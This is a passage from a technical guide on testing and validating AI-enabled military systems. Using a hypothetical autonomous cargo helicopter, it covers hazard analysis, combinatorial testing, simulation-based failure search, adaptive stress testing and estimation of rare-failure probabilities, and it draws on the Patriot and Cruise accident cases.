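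They found it very difficult and slow to list every hazard from scratch, even with experts in AI and in the job. Long lists also became repetitive and overwhelmed the people setting priorities. They therefore built a reusable model of the path from query to harm, in which a person enters a query, the system generates an answer, the person acts on it, and harm may follow. They derived six scenarios from this model. AI specialists rate the scenarios for technical risk, and users rate them for their effect on the mission.

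| Scenario | Technical risk | Mission impact | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor answers go undetected | High | High | Score the answers; test whether users and safeguards detect bad ones |
| A malicious user obtains malicious content | High | Moderate | Red-team the model and its safeguards |
| Users rely on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | Study users at work |
| Users cannot correct a poor answer | Low | High | Have users try corrections and fallbacks |
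| Someone puts the system to an unauthorised use | Low | Moderate | Red-team the safeguards |
| A harmless query produces unacceptable content | Low | Low | Red-team for the specific content |

The ratings apply only to this use. A public chatbot would probably have a much higher rating in the last row. The choice of test also depends on access. A tester who can use only the finished product can still study its users. Access to the search component lets a tester measure whether it retrieved the right documents.

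Charnetzki and Pomales show that the approach gives testers a short, workable list of hazards, but they report no test results, so they don't show that the list is right. They drew the hazards from existing literature, which makes the list quick to produce but unlikely to contain anything new. Suppose the system retrieves two reports that rest on the same informant and presents them as independent confirmation. This failure belongs under "poor answers go undetected", but that heading alone would not prompt a tester to test for it.

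### Covering combinations in few tests

Combinatorial testing deals with events whose parts are all known. Testers list the factors that could matter, choose a few values for each, and build a *covering array*, a set of tests in which every combination of values for any two (or three, or more) factors appears at least once.

Low sun, wet ground and a pale tarpaulin together cause the landing-site model to make a mistake. Three factors with two values each give eight combinations, but four tests can cover every pair of values from different factors.

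| Test | Sun | Ground | Tarpaulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Dry | No |
| 2 | High | Wet | Yes |
| 3 | Low | Dry | Yes |
| 4 | Low | Wet | No |

Low sun appears with wet ground in test 4 and with a tarpaulin in test 3, and wet ground appears with a tarpaulin in test 2, but no test includes all three. The helicopter would therefore pass all four tests and then fail in service. To cover every triple, the team would need all eight combinations, so the method would not reduce the number of tests here.

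The savings come with more factors. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of software that has to run on 72 possible combinations of operating system, browser, network protocol, processor and database. NIST covers every pair of these components in 10 tests. For the ten weather factors mentioned earlier, with eight settings each, there are more than a billion combinations. Any two factors have 64 pairs of settings and each flight can cover only one of them, so the team needs at least 64 flights to cover all pairs, and at least 512 to cover all triples. In general, NIST says, the number of tests grows in proportion to

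*v*ᵗ log *n*,

where *v* is the number of values per factor, *n* the number of factors and *t* the number of factors combined. Doubling the factors from 10 to 20 therefore adds only about 30% to the tests, but going from pairs to triples multiplies them by eight. With 300 landings, the army might manage the pairs in flight if it could order the weather. In practice, it would have to run most of them in simulation.

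Testing small combinations of factors is enough only if few faults need larger ones. NIST studied this from 1999 to 2004, using records of real software failures. In a NASA database application, a single factor triggered 67% of the failures, two or fewer triggered 93%, and three or fewer triggered 98%. The other applications it studied, which included medical devices, a browser and a server, showed a similar pattern, and no failure needed more than six factors. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, researchers have not since found a failure that needs more than six.

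NIST calls testing all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", although its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* adds that this does not guarantee finding every defect. NIST estimates that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, and considers it insufficient for mission-critical software.

Testers also have to reduce continuous quantities such as sun angle to a few values, and they need to know the right answer for every test. Finding the right answers is often harder. A computer can generate 1,000 landing scenes in minutes, but somebody still has to decide which ones contain a safe place to land.

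### Combinations and learned models

NIST's evidence comes from conventional software, where a fault is typically in one branch of the code. If a program fails whenever pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300, any test with such values will trigger the failure. A learned model has no such branch and may recognise 99 wet tarpaulins in low sun but miss the hundredth, so one test of a combination is weak evidence of how the model will handle other examples of that combination.

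In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how combined changes to an image and a question affect four open models that answer questions about images. They altered each image in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors, and applied every change at four strengths. Pairing the image changes with the question changes gave 400 tests for each of 1,500 questions. In one case, a model correctly answered "Black" when the image was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained a few misread characters, but it answered "Brown" when both changes occurred together.

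Two of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen family. Of the questions that these models answered correctly in the original form and under each change alone, they failed 29% and 26% under at least one combination of changes. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed, so an average over all tests would have made the models look almost perfect. Wan and Wang then checked what share of the vulnerable questions a tester would find with only 25 combined tests per question.

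| How the tester chooses 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for all pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| In an order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays did better than random choice but missed nearly half of the vulnerable questions. Testing the strongest changes identified vulnerable questions more reliably, but 14% and 11% of the questions that passed every test at maximum strength failed at some weaker combination. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed tests, about 90% failed again, so chance variation explains little of the gap.

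The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the changes were artificial. Even so, the last row suggests that when the contractor retrains the helicopter's landing-site model each month, the team should first test the combinations that earlier versions failed on. This works only if the team has kept complete records, and it will tend to find failures that resemble the old ones.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) instead predicts a model's results on larger combinations of changes from its results on smaller ones. Suppose a model classifies 90% of images correctly after one change, 80% after a second and 70% after a third. If the changes act independently, it should classify 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, correctly with all three. The changes are often not independent, so *TestifAI* trains a second model on the results of tests with one and two changes and uses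 it to predict the results with three and four. On five image and language tasks, the error in the overall average was under 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model under test.

This prediction could help the army decide which kinds of weather to examine more closely. It could not show that the helicopter misses no more than one person in a thousand, because a prediction error of even one percentage point is ten times that limit. It also covers only average accuracy, so it cannot identify which soldier the model will miss.

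Researchers have applied the same idea to things other than test conditions. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes DeepCT, which covers combinations of activity among a network's artificial neurons, and LV-CIT, which builds composite images to cover combinations of objects. For the helicopter, LV-CIT would mean building pictures with a person, a wire and a vehicle in every combination. In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (2025), Lanus, Lee and colleagues counted how often combinations occur in a dataset. In their pilot study, an uneven mix sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding data did not always undo the effect. A team that finds few pictures of wet tarpaulins in the training set therefore has good reason to test them, but cannot assume that adding more pictures will fix poor performance.

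All of these methods test only the factors that someone has listed, so no array will include the new marking foam if nobody has heard of it.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard for road vehicles, helps engineers account for events they have not listed. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design or its specification is inadequate for the situation. A typical example is a camera that has no fault but mistakes a white lorry for the sky. The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

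| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Landing on dry ground in clear air | A person lying in snow on the landing site |
| Unknown | A new colour of supply crate that has no effect on the model | The new marking foam |

For known hazardous scenarios, engineers improve the design or restrict its use, then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. To look for unknown ones, they analyse, simulate and drive under varied conditions. Any scenario they find becomes a known one that they can work on. They aim to shrink the unknown hazardous group until the developer can argue that its remaining risk is acceptable.

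Diagrams of the four groups usually show them as areas, but nobody can measure the area of the unknown hazardous group, and how often its scenarios occur matters more than how many there are. A team might find 500 hazardous scenarios that would each occur once a century and miss the foam, which is about to arrive at every outpost. The group can also grow while the team works, because a software update or a new use of the vehicle can make a familiar scenario hazardous.

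### What two lists missed

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. An American F-16 pilot also fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him, but nobody died.

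The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found that several factors contributed to the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because the criteria were broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world. The Tornado did not respond to the signal used to identify friendly aircraft, most likely because its equipment had lost power. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second identification method. Its own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace. Their training had emphasised fast reactions and trust in the system.

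Each factor was easy to imagine, and a tester could have tried any one alone. But testing every combination of two or even three factors would not have guaranteed a test with all five together.

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report and found that the identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises. In the terms of ISO 21448, this was a known hazardous scenario that nobody had fixed. The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war in an area with some 60 Patriot units, so there were potentially millions of occasions on which a unit observed a friendly aircraft. If there were 3 million such occasions, an error with a one-in-a-million chance per observation would cause three incidents on average.

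The second case is a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. According to their January 2024 report, the taxi's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The taxi was designed to pull over after a side impact to avoid blocking traffic. If the software had registered a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the taxi would have stayed where it was. A side camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them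 as a person.

Pulling over was a safety feature, and in most minor collisions it would have been the right response. The dangerous case arose just after the first accident. Hazard lists often end with the collision because they are meant to prevent it. The helicopter's list has the same weakness, since it covers landing on a person but not what the aircraft does next. If the computer treats the contact as a bad landing site and climbs away, it could lift someone caught on the landing gear.

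With hindsight, STPA would easily identify the Cruise scenario as a command to move given while a person is under the vehicle. That is poor evidence that analysts would have found it beforehand. Leveson and Thomas cite better evidence from cases in which analysts who had not been told about an accident found its cause with STPA but not with other methods. They do not say how often STPA also failed. Waiting for the scenario to occur in traffic would have been impractical. Cruise estimated in its recall notice that, without a fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

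### Estimating what is still unseen

A log of past surprises gives some idea of how often new ones will appear, although no method can list the ones that remain. The statistician I. J. Good published a rule for estimating this rate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

Suppose the helicopter fleet completes 20,000 landings in its first two years, and the army logs every surprise by kind. Eight kinds have appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next landing brings a kind not yet in the log is

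*n*₁/*N* = 8/20,000 = 4/10,000,

where *n*₁ is the number of kinds seen once and *N* is the number of landings. To see why, take one landing out of the log and check whether it produced a kind of surprise that appears nowhere else. This is true of exactly 8 of the 20,000 landings. Each of those 8 would have brought something new if it had come last. If the order of the landings does not matter, the next one has about the same chance. Kinds that have already appeared many times do not affect the estimate, because another case of them would not be new.

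At this rate, the fleet would meet about four new kinds of surprise in its next 10,000 landings, or slightly fewer, because each discovery leaves fewer kinds unseen. The estimate is rough when *n*₁ is small. Its standard error is approximately √(*n*₁ + 2*n*₂)/*N*, where *n*₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If three kinds have appeared twice, the standard error is about 1.9 in 10,000, and a 95% range is from well under 1 to nearly 8 in 10,000.

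This is the chance of a new kind of surprise, not the chance of harm. Most new kinds may be harmless, such as an unfamiliar crate that causes one needless abort. If one new surprise in 1,000 leads to the aircraft striking a person, the unseen kinds contribute 0.4 people struck per million landings, within the army's threshold of one per million. If the share is one in 100, they contribute 4 per million and exceed the threshold on their own. The share cannot be determined from the log, because these kinds have not happened yet. Harm can also come from familiar kinds, which the estimate leaves out, so a fleet could go a year without a new kind of surprise and still hit someone lying in the snow.

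The army also has to decide what counts as a kind. If it logs "glare from wet tarpaulin" and "glare from wet metal" separately, it may have two kinds seen once each, but if it logs both as "glare", it has one kind seen twice. A contractor who wants a low estimate has a reason to choose broad categories, so the army should set the categories before it counts.

Like any failure probability, the estimate holds only for the operational profile it is based on. People also can't log a surprise they don't notice. If the helicopter lands three metres from a sleeping soldier whom the model never detected, the log may record only a normal delivery.

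## Searching simulations for failures

A log of surprises grows only as fast as the fleet flies, but a program can try thousands of simulated landings overnight and use each result to choose the next. It can therefore test combinations of conditions that no tester wrote down. For example, it might find that low sun, wet ground and a pale tarpaulin together cause the landing-site model to make a mistake, if the simulator can vary all three.

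### The search loop

The loop has five parts:

- a *simulator*, which computes how the aircraft and its surroundings change from moment to moment
- the *system under test*, here the flight computer with its landing-site model
- *disturbances*, the conditions that the program may change, such as gusts, sun angle or errors in sensor readings
- a *measure of closeness to failure*, which gives each run a number
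- a *search rule*, which uses those numbers to choose the next disturbances

Suppose the failure is accepting soft ground as firm. The model gives each site a firmness score from 0 to 1 and accepts it at 0.8 or more. For a soft site, closeness to failure is measured by the margin, which is 0.8 minus the score. A soft site that scores 0.2 has a margin of 0.6, and a margin of zero or less is a failure.

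| Run | Height of the sun | Wetness of the ground | Paleness of the tarpaulin | Margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50° | 20% | 30% | 0.60 | Lower the sun |
| 2 | 35° | 20% | 30% | 0.52 | Keep the change; dry the ground |
| 3 | 35° | 10% | 30% | 0.58 | Go back to run 2; wet the ground |
| 4 | 35° | 60% | 30% | 0.41 | Keep the change; lower the sun again |
| 5 | 15° | 60% | 30% | 0.25 | Keep the change; try a paler tarpaulin |
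| 6 | 15° | 60% | 80% | −0.05 | Report a failure |

A real search usually takes hundreds or thousands of runs but works the same way. If the team had recorded only "pass" or "fail", the first five runs would have looked identical, and the program would have had no basis for choosing what to try next.

Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* distinguishes three goals for a program that searches simulations for failures: to find any failure, to find the most likely failure, or to estimate how likely failure is overall. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers sampling methods for these goals before turning to formal methods, which analyse everything a mathematical model of the system could do. A formal proof can rule out failures in the model, but large systems have too many possible states to check exhaustively. Simulation can handle such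 systems, but it can't guarantee that there are no failures.

### Falsification by optimisation

*Falsification* means searching for any run that breaks a stated requirement. Engineers write the requirement in a logic that includes time, and fixed rules turn it into a margin. For the requirement that the helicopter never come within 10 metres of a person, the margin is

min over *t* of (distance at time *t* − 10 metres),

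so the closest moment of the descent decides the result. If two requirements must both hold, the margin of the pair is the smaller of the two. If either is enough, it is the larger. The program then looks for disturbances that make the margin as small as possible, and stops when it falls below zero.

Wind can vary in infinitely many ways during a descent, so engineers first describe it with a few numbers. Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues explain in *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems* that this step turns the search for bugs into an ordinary optimisation problem. For example, engineers might describe the wind during a 40-second descent with eight speeds, one for every five seconds, but the search could then never try a two-second gust.

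One common search rule, *simulated annealing*, makes small random changes to the conditions and keeps those that reduce the margin. It also sometimes accepts changes that increase the margin, but less often as the search goes on. This helps it avoid getting stuck where every small change increases the margin but a very different set of conditions would cause a failure.

The program compares margins as plain numbers, even when they have different units and the comparison is meaningless. Suppose the helicopter must stay at least 10 metres from people and never tilt more than 15 degrees. If it comes within 12 metres and tilts 12 degrees during a run, its margins are 2 metres and 3 degrees. Because 2 is smaller than 3, the program tries to bring the helicopter closer to people. Engineers can divide each margin by a typical range, but their choice of range affects which failures the search finds.

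*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly competition in which six falsification tools took part. The test problems included a pacemaker, a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, and a system that should stop an F-16 from hitting the ground. In the F-16 problem, the aircraft starts with its nose 63 to 72 degrees below the horizon, and the tool chooses the exact roll, pitch and yaw. The tool succeeds if the aircraft hits the ground within 15 simulated seconds. Two of the tools were limited to 1,500 runs, enough for a regular grid of only about 11 values per angle.

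Those two tools save simulation runs in different ways. ARIsTEO is for models that take hours to simulate once. It builds a fast approximation of the model, searches the approximation for failures, and checks each one on the original. If the original does not fail, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the approximation. ATheNA lets engineers add their own measure of how close a run is to failure to the automatic one. For the competition, its developers wrote these measures by reverse-engineering the test problems, so comparing ATheNA with the other tools partly compares the engineers using them. An army could have the same difficulty if a contractor's search does well because the contractor's staff already know where the aircraft is weak.

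The competition also requires each team to submit the exact inputs that caused a failure, and one of the organisers checks that they break the requirement. The helicopter's test team should ask its contractor for the same evidence.

### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification may find a failure that needs a gust no outpost will ever see. In *adaptive stress testing*, the program looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The program controls the disturbances, and its reward has three parts:

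- at every step before the end, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability density
- at the end, a fixed bonus if the system failed
- at the end, a penalty equal to the miss distance if it did not

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the paths that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is the most likely.

Suppose gusts at the outpost follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 knots. A gust of *z* standard deviations then adds −*z*²/2 to the reward, up to a constant. With a bonus of 100, three descents near a power line might score as follows.

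| Descent | Reward from the gusts | Reward at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gusts; passes 20 metres from the line | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| One gust of 40 knots; hits the line | −32 | 100 | 68 |
| Four gusts of 10 knots; hits the line | −8 | 100 | 92 |

The two collisions' scores differ by 24, so the path with four moderate gusts is e²⁴, or about 26 billion, times more likely than the one with a single violent gust. The bonus has to be large enough for collisions to outscore safe descents. With no bonus, the calm descent would score −5 if it passed 5 metres from the line, beating both collisions. The calculation also assumes, as Lee and colleagues do, that disturbances at different moments are independent. Real gusts tend to come in spells, which would make the four-gust path even more likely.

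To find high-scoring paths, Lee and colleagues use *Monte Carlo tree search*. The program builds a tree in which each branch is one choice of disturbance, and at each branching point it follows the branch with the highest value of

average reward so far + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of visits to that point, *n* is the number of times it has taken that branch, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours branches that have worked well, and the second favours branches it has rarely tried. Because there are endless possible disturbances, the program adds new branches slowly. With the settings in their study, a point would have about 25 branches after 100 visits.

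The method only has to set the *seed*, the number that starts the simulator's random-number generator, so it works without access to the simulator's internal workings. The same series of seeds always produces the same flight, so developers can replay a failure exactly.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined failure as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The program controlled how the simulated pilots flew, within a statistical model based on radar records of American air traffic. The pilots obeyed the first warning after five seconds and later ones after three.

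| Search | Starting situations | Simulated flights for each | Situations with a near collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| Three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |

For two aircraft, ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found no near collisions. The program started from situations likely to lead to a near collision and then steered the pilots towards one, so the 18% is not an accident rate.

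Some of the failures pointed to weaknesses in the design. In several encounters, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In the three-aircraft search, all three sometimes received conflicting messages about who should climb, and the system told them all to follow the same climb rate. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, but the search found it without using that knowledge.

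Lee and colleagues also ran two systems side by side to find encounters in which one failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 near collisions with ACAS X that its predecessor, TCAS, avoided, and 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. This comparison would suit the helicopter, whose contractor retrains the model every month. The team can search for landings that the old version handled safely and the new one does not, rather than for any failure of the new version.

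*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) later applied the method to cars. It reported that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose disturbances, needed less computation than tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) looked for inconsistencies in the lateral path that an airliner's computer predicts. Their method found more failures than the baseline methods did, and those failures were more likely to occur.

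### Mapping the boundary and varying everything

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends *boundary search*, which concentrates runs where the system's behaviour changes fastest. Suppose a simulator gives these results for the helicopter at four heights of the sun.

| Height of the sun | 5° | 10° | 20° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful landings | 62% | 65% | 97% | 98% |

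Success rises by 32 percentage points between sun elevations of 10° and 20°, and by no more than 3 points between any other neighboring test angles. The program then runs more landings at 15°, finds which half of the interval contains most of the change, and divides that half again. Five steps would locate the change to within about a third of a degree. The army could then forbid landings when the sun is too low, or test the real aircraft near the boundary. The Department of Defense suggests using these regions to decide where to concentrate real-world testing.

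The method is weak at finding isolated failures in regions that look smooth. If the model fails only when the sun is at 31°, passing results at 20° and 40° won't lead the program to test the angles between them. Learned models can fail this way, so the team should keep some of its runs for randomly chosen conditions.

*Automatic domain randomisation* varies the simulated surroundings, such as light, weather and terrain, along with the machine's properties, such as sensor noise and the limits of its motors. Testers choose the ranges, but the program does not use earlier failures to pick later runs. Developers first used the technique to train models, and the Department of Defense now also recommends it for testing.

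Random variation is inefficient for finding very rare failures. If one combination in 100,000 causes a failure, 10,000 random runs have less than a 10% chance of including it. However, random variation doesn't need a measure of how close a run came to failure, so it can find a failure even when similar runs show no sign of one. The Department of Defense notes that setting realistic ranges takes expert knowledge, and that bias in the randomisation can skew the results, for example if dust is far more common in the runs than in the operational profile. A team should also find out what the contractor used in training. If the same program generated both the training and test scenes, the model may perform well only because it has learned patterns specific to that program.

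### Generating scenarios with a learned model

Newer methods use a generative model to propose the scenarios. A *diffusion model* learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses one to produce sequences of sensor errors that lead a simulated self-driving car into a collision. The study proposes three measures for judging such a generator:

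- *failure rate*, the share of its scenarios that end in a collision
- *density*, how closely they match the most common kinds of real failure in the simulator
- *coverage*, how much of the variety of those failures they include

Suppose one generator produces 1,000 landings for the helicopter, of which 950 fail, all because of glare from a tarpaulin. Another produces 400 failures of five different kinds. The team would learn more from the second generator, even though the first has a much higher failure rate. The study's baseline is a simpler method that repeatedly adjusts a bell-shaped distribution towards the failures.

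Calculating density and coverage requires knowing the true mix of failures, which the study estimates by running many ordinary random simulations. This is a fair check when failures are common enough for random simulation to find them. For a failure that occurs once in 100 million landings, there would be nothing to compare the generator's output with.

*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) addresses a related problem. A failure may need both unusual surroundings and unusual behaviour within them. If one scene in 1,000 can cause a failure, and one landing in 1,000 in such a scene goes wrong, a random run fails only once in a million. DiffTilt treats the scene and the landing as one object and shifts probability towards failures by a rule of the form

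new weight = old probability × e^(λ × score),

followed by rescaling so that the total is one. If a failed landing scores 1 and any other scores 0, then λ = 10 multiplies the weight of failures by about 22,000. The one-in-a-million failure would then appear in about 2% of runs.

The paper proves that this shift increases the share of failures and does better than choosing the scene first and the behaviour second. Both results concern the distribution that the diffusion model has learned. If the new marking foam has zero probability in that distribution, a 22,000-fold increase leaves it at zero.

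The same caution applies to a military study that promises to find "black swans", rare catastrophes that no tester has foreseen. In *A Digital Engineering Approach to Testing Modern AI and Complex Systems*, Guerci, Gogineni and colleagues propose a three-phase method for testing AI and demonstrate it on a radar that detects moving vehicles. A 2025 blog post of the same name summarises their results.

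In the first phase, the team used a radar simulator to produce 5,000 maps of reflections and measured how accurately three neural networks located the targets. In the second, it made the unwanted reflections from the ground four times as strong. Performance fell sharply, so the team enlarged the simulated antenna from 10 by 5 elements to 20 by 10. In the third, it trained a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network produces examples and another is trained to distinguish them from the originals. This system made a map in under 4 milliseconds, compared with 900 for the simulator, and its maps reproduced terrain features such as rivers and lakes.

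The results for this last phase therefore concern speed and realism, not finding black swans. The weakness that led to the new antenna came from the second phase, in which engineers chose what to make worse themselves. A generator that is more than 200 times faster is valuable because it lets a team search far more maps. But a network trained to imitate existing maps will tend to produce similar ones, and a black swan by definition differs from what came before.

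### What a search cannot find

A search can find only failures that its simulator can represent. The simulated ACAS X aircraft had perfect sensors, so Lee and colleagues could not have found a near collision caused by sensor noise. Similarly, if the helicopter's simulator treats every surface as reflecting laser light in a familiar way, no search will find the foam until somebody adds a material that scatters the beam.

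Simulators can also produce failures that would not happen in service. Some of the near collisions happened only when a pilot manoeuvred hard against the warning before obeying it. Others happened only when a pilot in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues considered these sudden manoeuvres even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the earlier alert that real pilots receive about nearby traffic. Fixing an unrealistic failure can make the real system worse. Designers could have made ACAS X react sooner to the sudden manoeuvres, but it would then have given more unnecessary warnings on ordinary flights.

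A simulator that is accurate on average may still be a poor place to search for failures, because a search can find errors in the simulator as readily as weaknesses in the aircraft. Suppose one simulated scene in 1,000 contains a rendering error that fools the landing-site model, and one in 10,000 contains a genuine failure. If the search is equally good at finding both, ten of every eleven failures it reports will be false.

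The number of failures is also a poor measure of how much a team has learned. The 28 near collisions that affected only ACAS X came from just 10 of the 2,700 starting situations. Lee and colleagues sorted their two-aircraft failures into groups by hand. A team can also exclude conditions close to a failure it has already found, so that the search moves elsewhere, but excluding too wide a range may hide a second problem near the first.

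A search that finds no failure is only weak evidence that none exists. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft searches, the program found no near collision, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. The rule of three does not apply to these results because it assumes independent trials from the operational profile, whereas a search chooses its runs deliberately. Running 100,000 searched landings without a failure therefore does not put an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 on the failure probability.

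A team can test the search itself by planting 20 known faults in copies of the landing-site model and asking another group to search for them. For example, the team could remove all pictures of people lying down from one copy's training data. If the group finds 16 of the faults, the search can find faults of that sort. It may still be much worse at finding faults that the team could not imagine.

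### Checking the simulator and flying the failures

The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that digital engineering cannot replace real-world testing of complex phenomena. It also found that models detailed enough to be useful require modern tools and specialised staff. The helicopter team therefore has to pay for both the simulator and the flights used to check it.

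The most direct check is to reproduce real flights in the simulator. For each of its 100 flights with dummies, the team can set the simulator to the same terrain, light and approach, then compare the model's scores for the dummy in the real and simulated images.

| Conditions | Average score in flight | Average score in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Dust or snow | 0.55 | 0.80 |

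With these results, the simulator would be a reasonable guide in clear air, but it would make people in dust or snow much too easy to see. A search of simulated dust or snow scenes could find no failures even though the real aircraft was missing dummies in those conditions. The simulated and real averages can also match by chance, so the team should check whether the same scenes are difficult in both.

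Even a close match between simulation and flight holds only for the conditions flown. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) warn that controlled tests by contractors and developmental testers may not capture the complications of real operations. They propose combining evidence from models and tests of different *fidelity*, or closeness to reality. For the helicopter, a crude simulator might run 100,000 landings and find 500 failures, a detailed one might reproduce 60 of those, and the team might fly 10. The crude simulator will also have passed some landings that would fail in the detailed one, so the team should rerun a random sample of the passes to look for failures it missed.

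Before trying to reproduce a simulated failure in a flight test, the team can rerun the simulation with small changes. A failure that recurs in 60 of 100 runs with slightly different light and approach is worth a flight, since nobody can reproduce a scene exactly outdoors. A failure that disappears after almost any change would probably not recur on a particular flight, but thousands of such isolated failures could still add up to a serious risk.

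To recreate the tarpaulin failure, the team would soak the ground, lay out a pale tarpaulin and fly when the sun is about 15° above the horizon. Ten approaches without a mistake would not prove the simulator wrong, because even if the real aircraft made the mistake on one approach in five, it would have an 11% chance of making none in ten. The team has already assigned all 300 of its flights, so it would have to hold some back until it has the search results.

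Testing a known failure in flight is dangerous, and the Department of Defense recommends *runtime assurance*, a separate, predictable monitor that can take control from the system under test. On the helicopter, the monitor might force a climb at 15 metres if the ground below is soft, regardless of the landing-site model's output. The team can then record the model's mistake without losing the aircraft.

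The Department of Defense also recommends recording what happens inside the system, including sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings and the steps towards a decision. These records help explain why results differ between simulation and flight. If the camera image matches the simulated one but the laser scan does not, the team knows which part of the simulator to repair. If both match and the model still decides differently, a small difference in the input may have been enough to change the decision. Once the team has confirmed a failure, the department advises keeping the case and rerunning it after every software change.

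## Estimating how likely a rare failure is

Suppose a search finds a simulated landing in which the model misses a soldier crouching on wet gravel. Such a landing might happen once in 10,000 deliveries or once in 10 billion. The army's threshold is one person struck per million landings, so the army cannot judge from this example alone whether the helicopter passes. To compare a failure with the threshold, the team must estimate the failure's probability, which requires a model of how likely each set of conditions is. Stanford AI Lab notes that such a model can come from experts or from recorded data.

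### Plain random simulation

The simplest method is to draw *N* landings at random from the operational profile, simulate them and divide the number of failures by *N*. Statisticians call this *Monte Carlo* simulation. If each landing fails with probability *p*, the estimate has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). Dividing by *p* gives the *relative error*, which for small *p* is about

1/√(*Np*).

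Since *Np* is the expected number of failures, the precision of the estimate depends on how many failures the team sees. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or 100 million runs if the failure rate is one in a million. At one second per run, that would take a single computer more than three years. (The 3 million landings without a failure that the rule of three requires would show only that the rate is below one in a million.) *Bayesian subset simulation* (Bect, Li and Vazquez, 2016) gives an example with a slower simulator. If each run takes 10 minutes, measuring even a one-in-a-thousand failure this precisely takes almost two years.

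Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, points out that the error of plain simulation does not depend on how many variables describe a run, and that engineers often use plain simulation to check more sophisticated methods. Those methods need fewer runs because they make assumptions about where the failures are, which plain simulation does not.

### Importance sampling

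In *importance sampling*, the team draws conditions from a distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for having done so. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability of conditions *x*, *q*(*x*) the probability with which the team samples them, and *f*(*x*) equal 1 if the landing fails and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is the sum of *f*(*x*)*p*(*x*) over all conditions, and multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves it unchanged:

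P(failure) = Σ *f*(*x*) *p*(*x*) = Σ *f*(*x*) [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] *q*(*x*).

The right-hand side is the average of *f*(*x*)*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) when *x* is drawn from *q*. So the team simulates *N* landings drawn from *q*, gives each failure the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), adds up the weights and divides by *N*. On average, this equals the true failure probability, as long as *q* is above zero wherever a failure is possible. The test team did something similar when it moved flights into dust and snow and then weighted the results by the profile.

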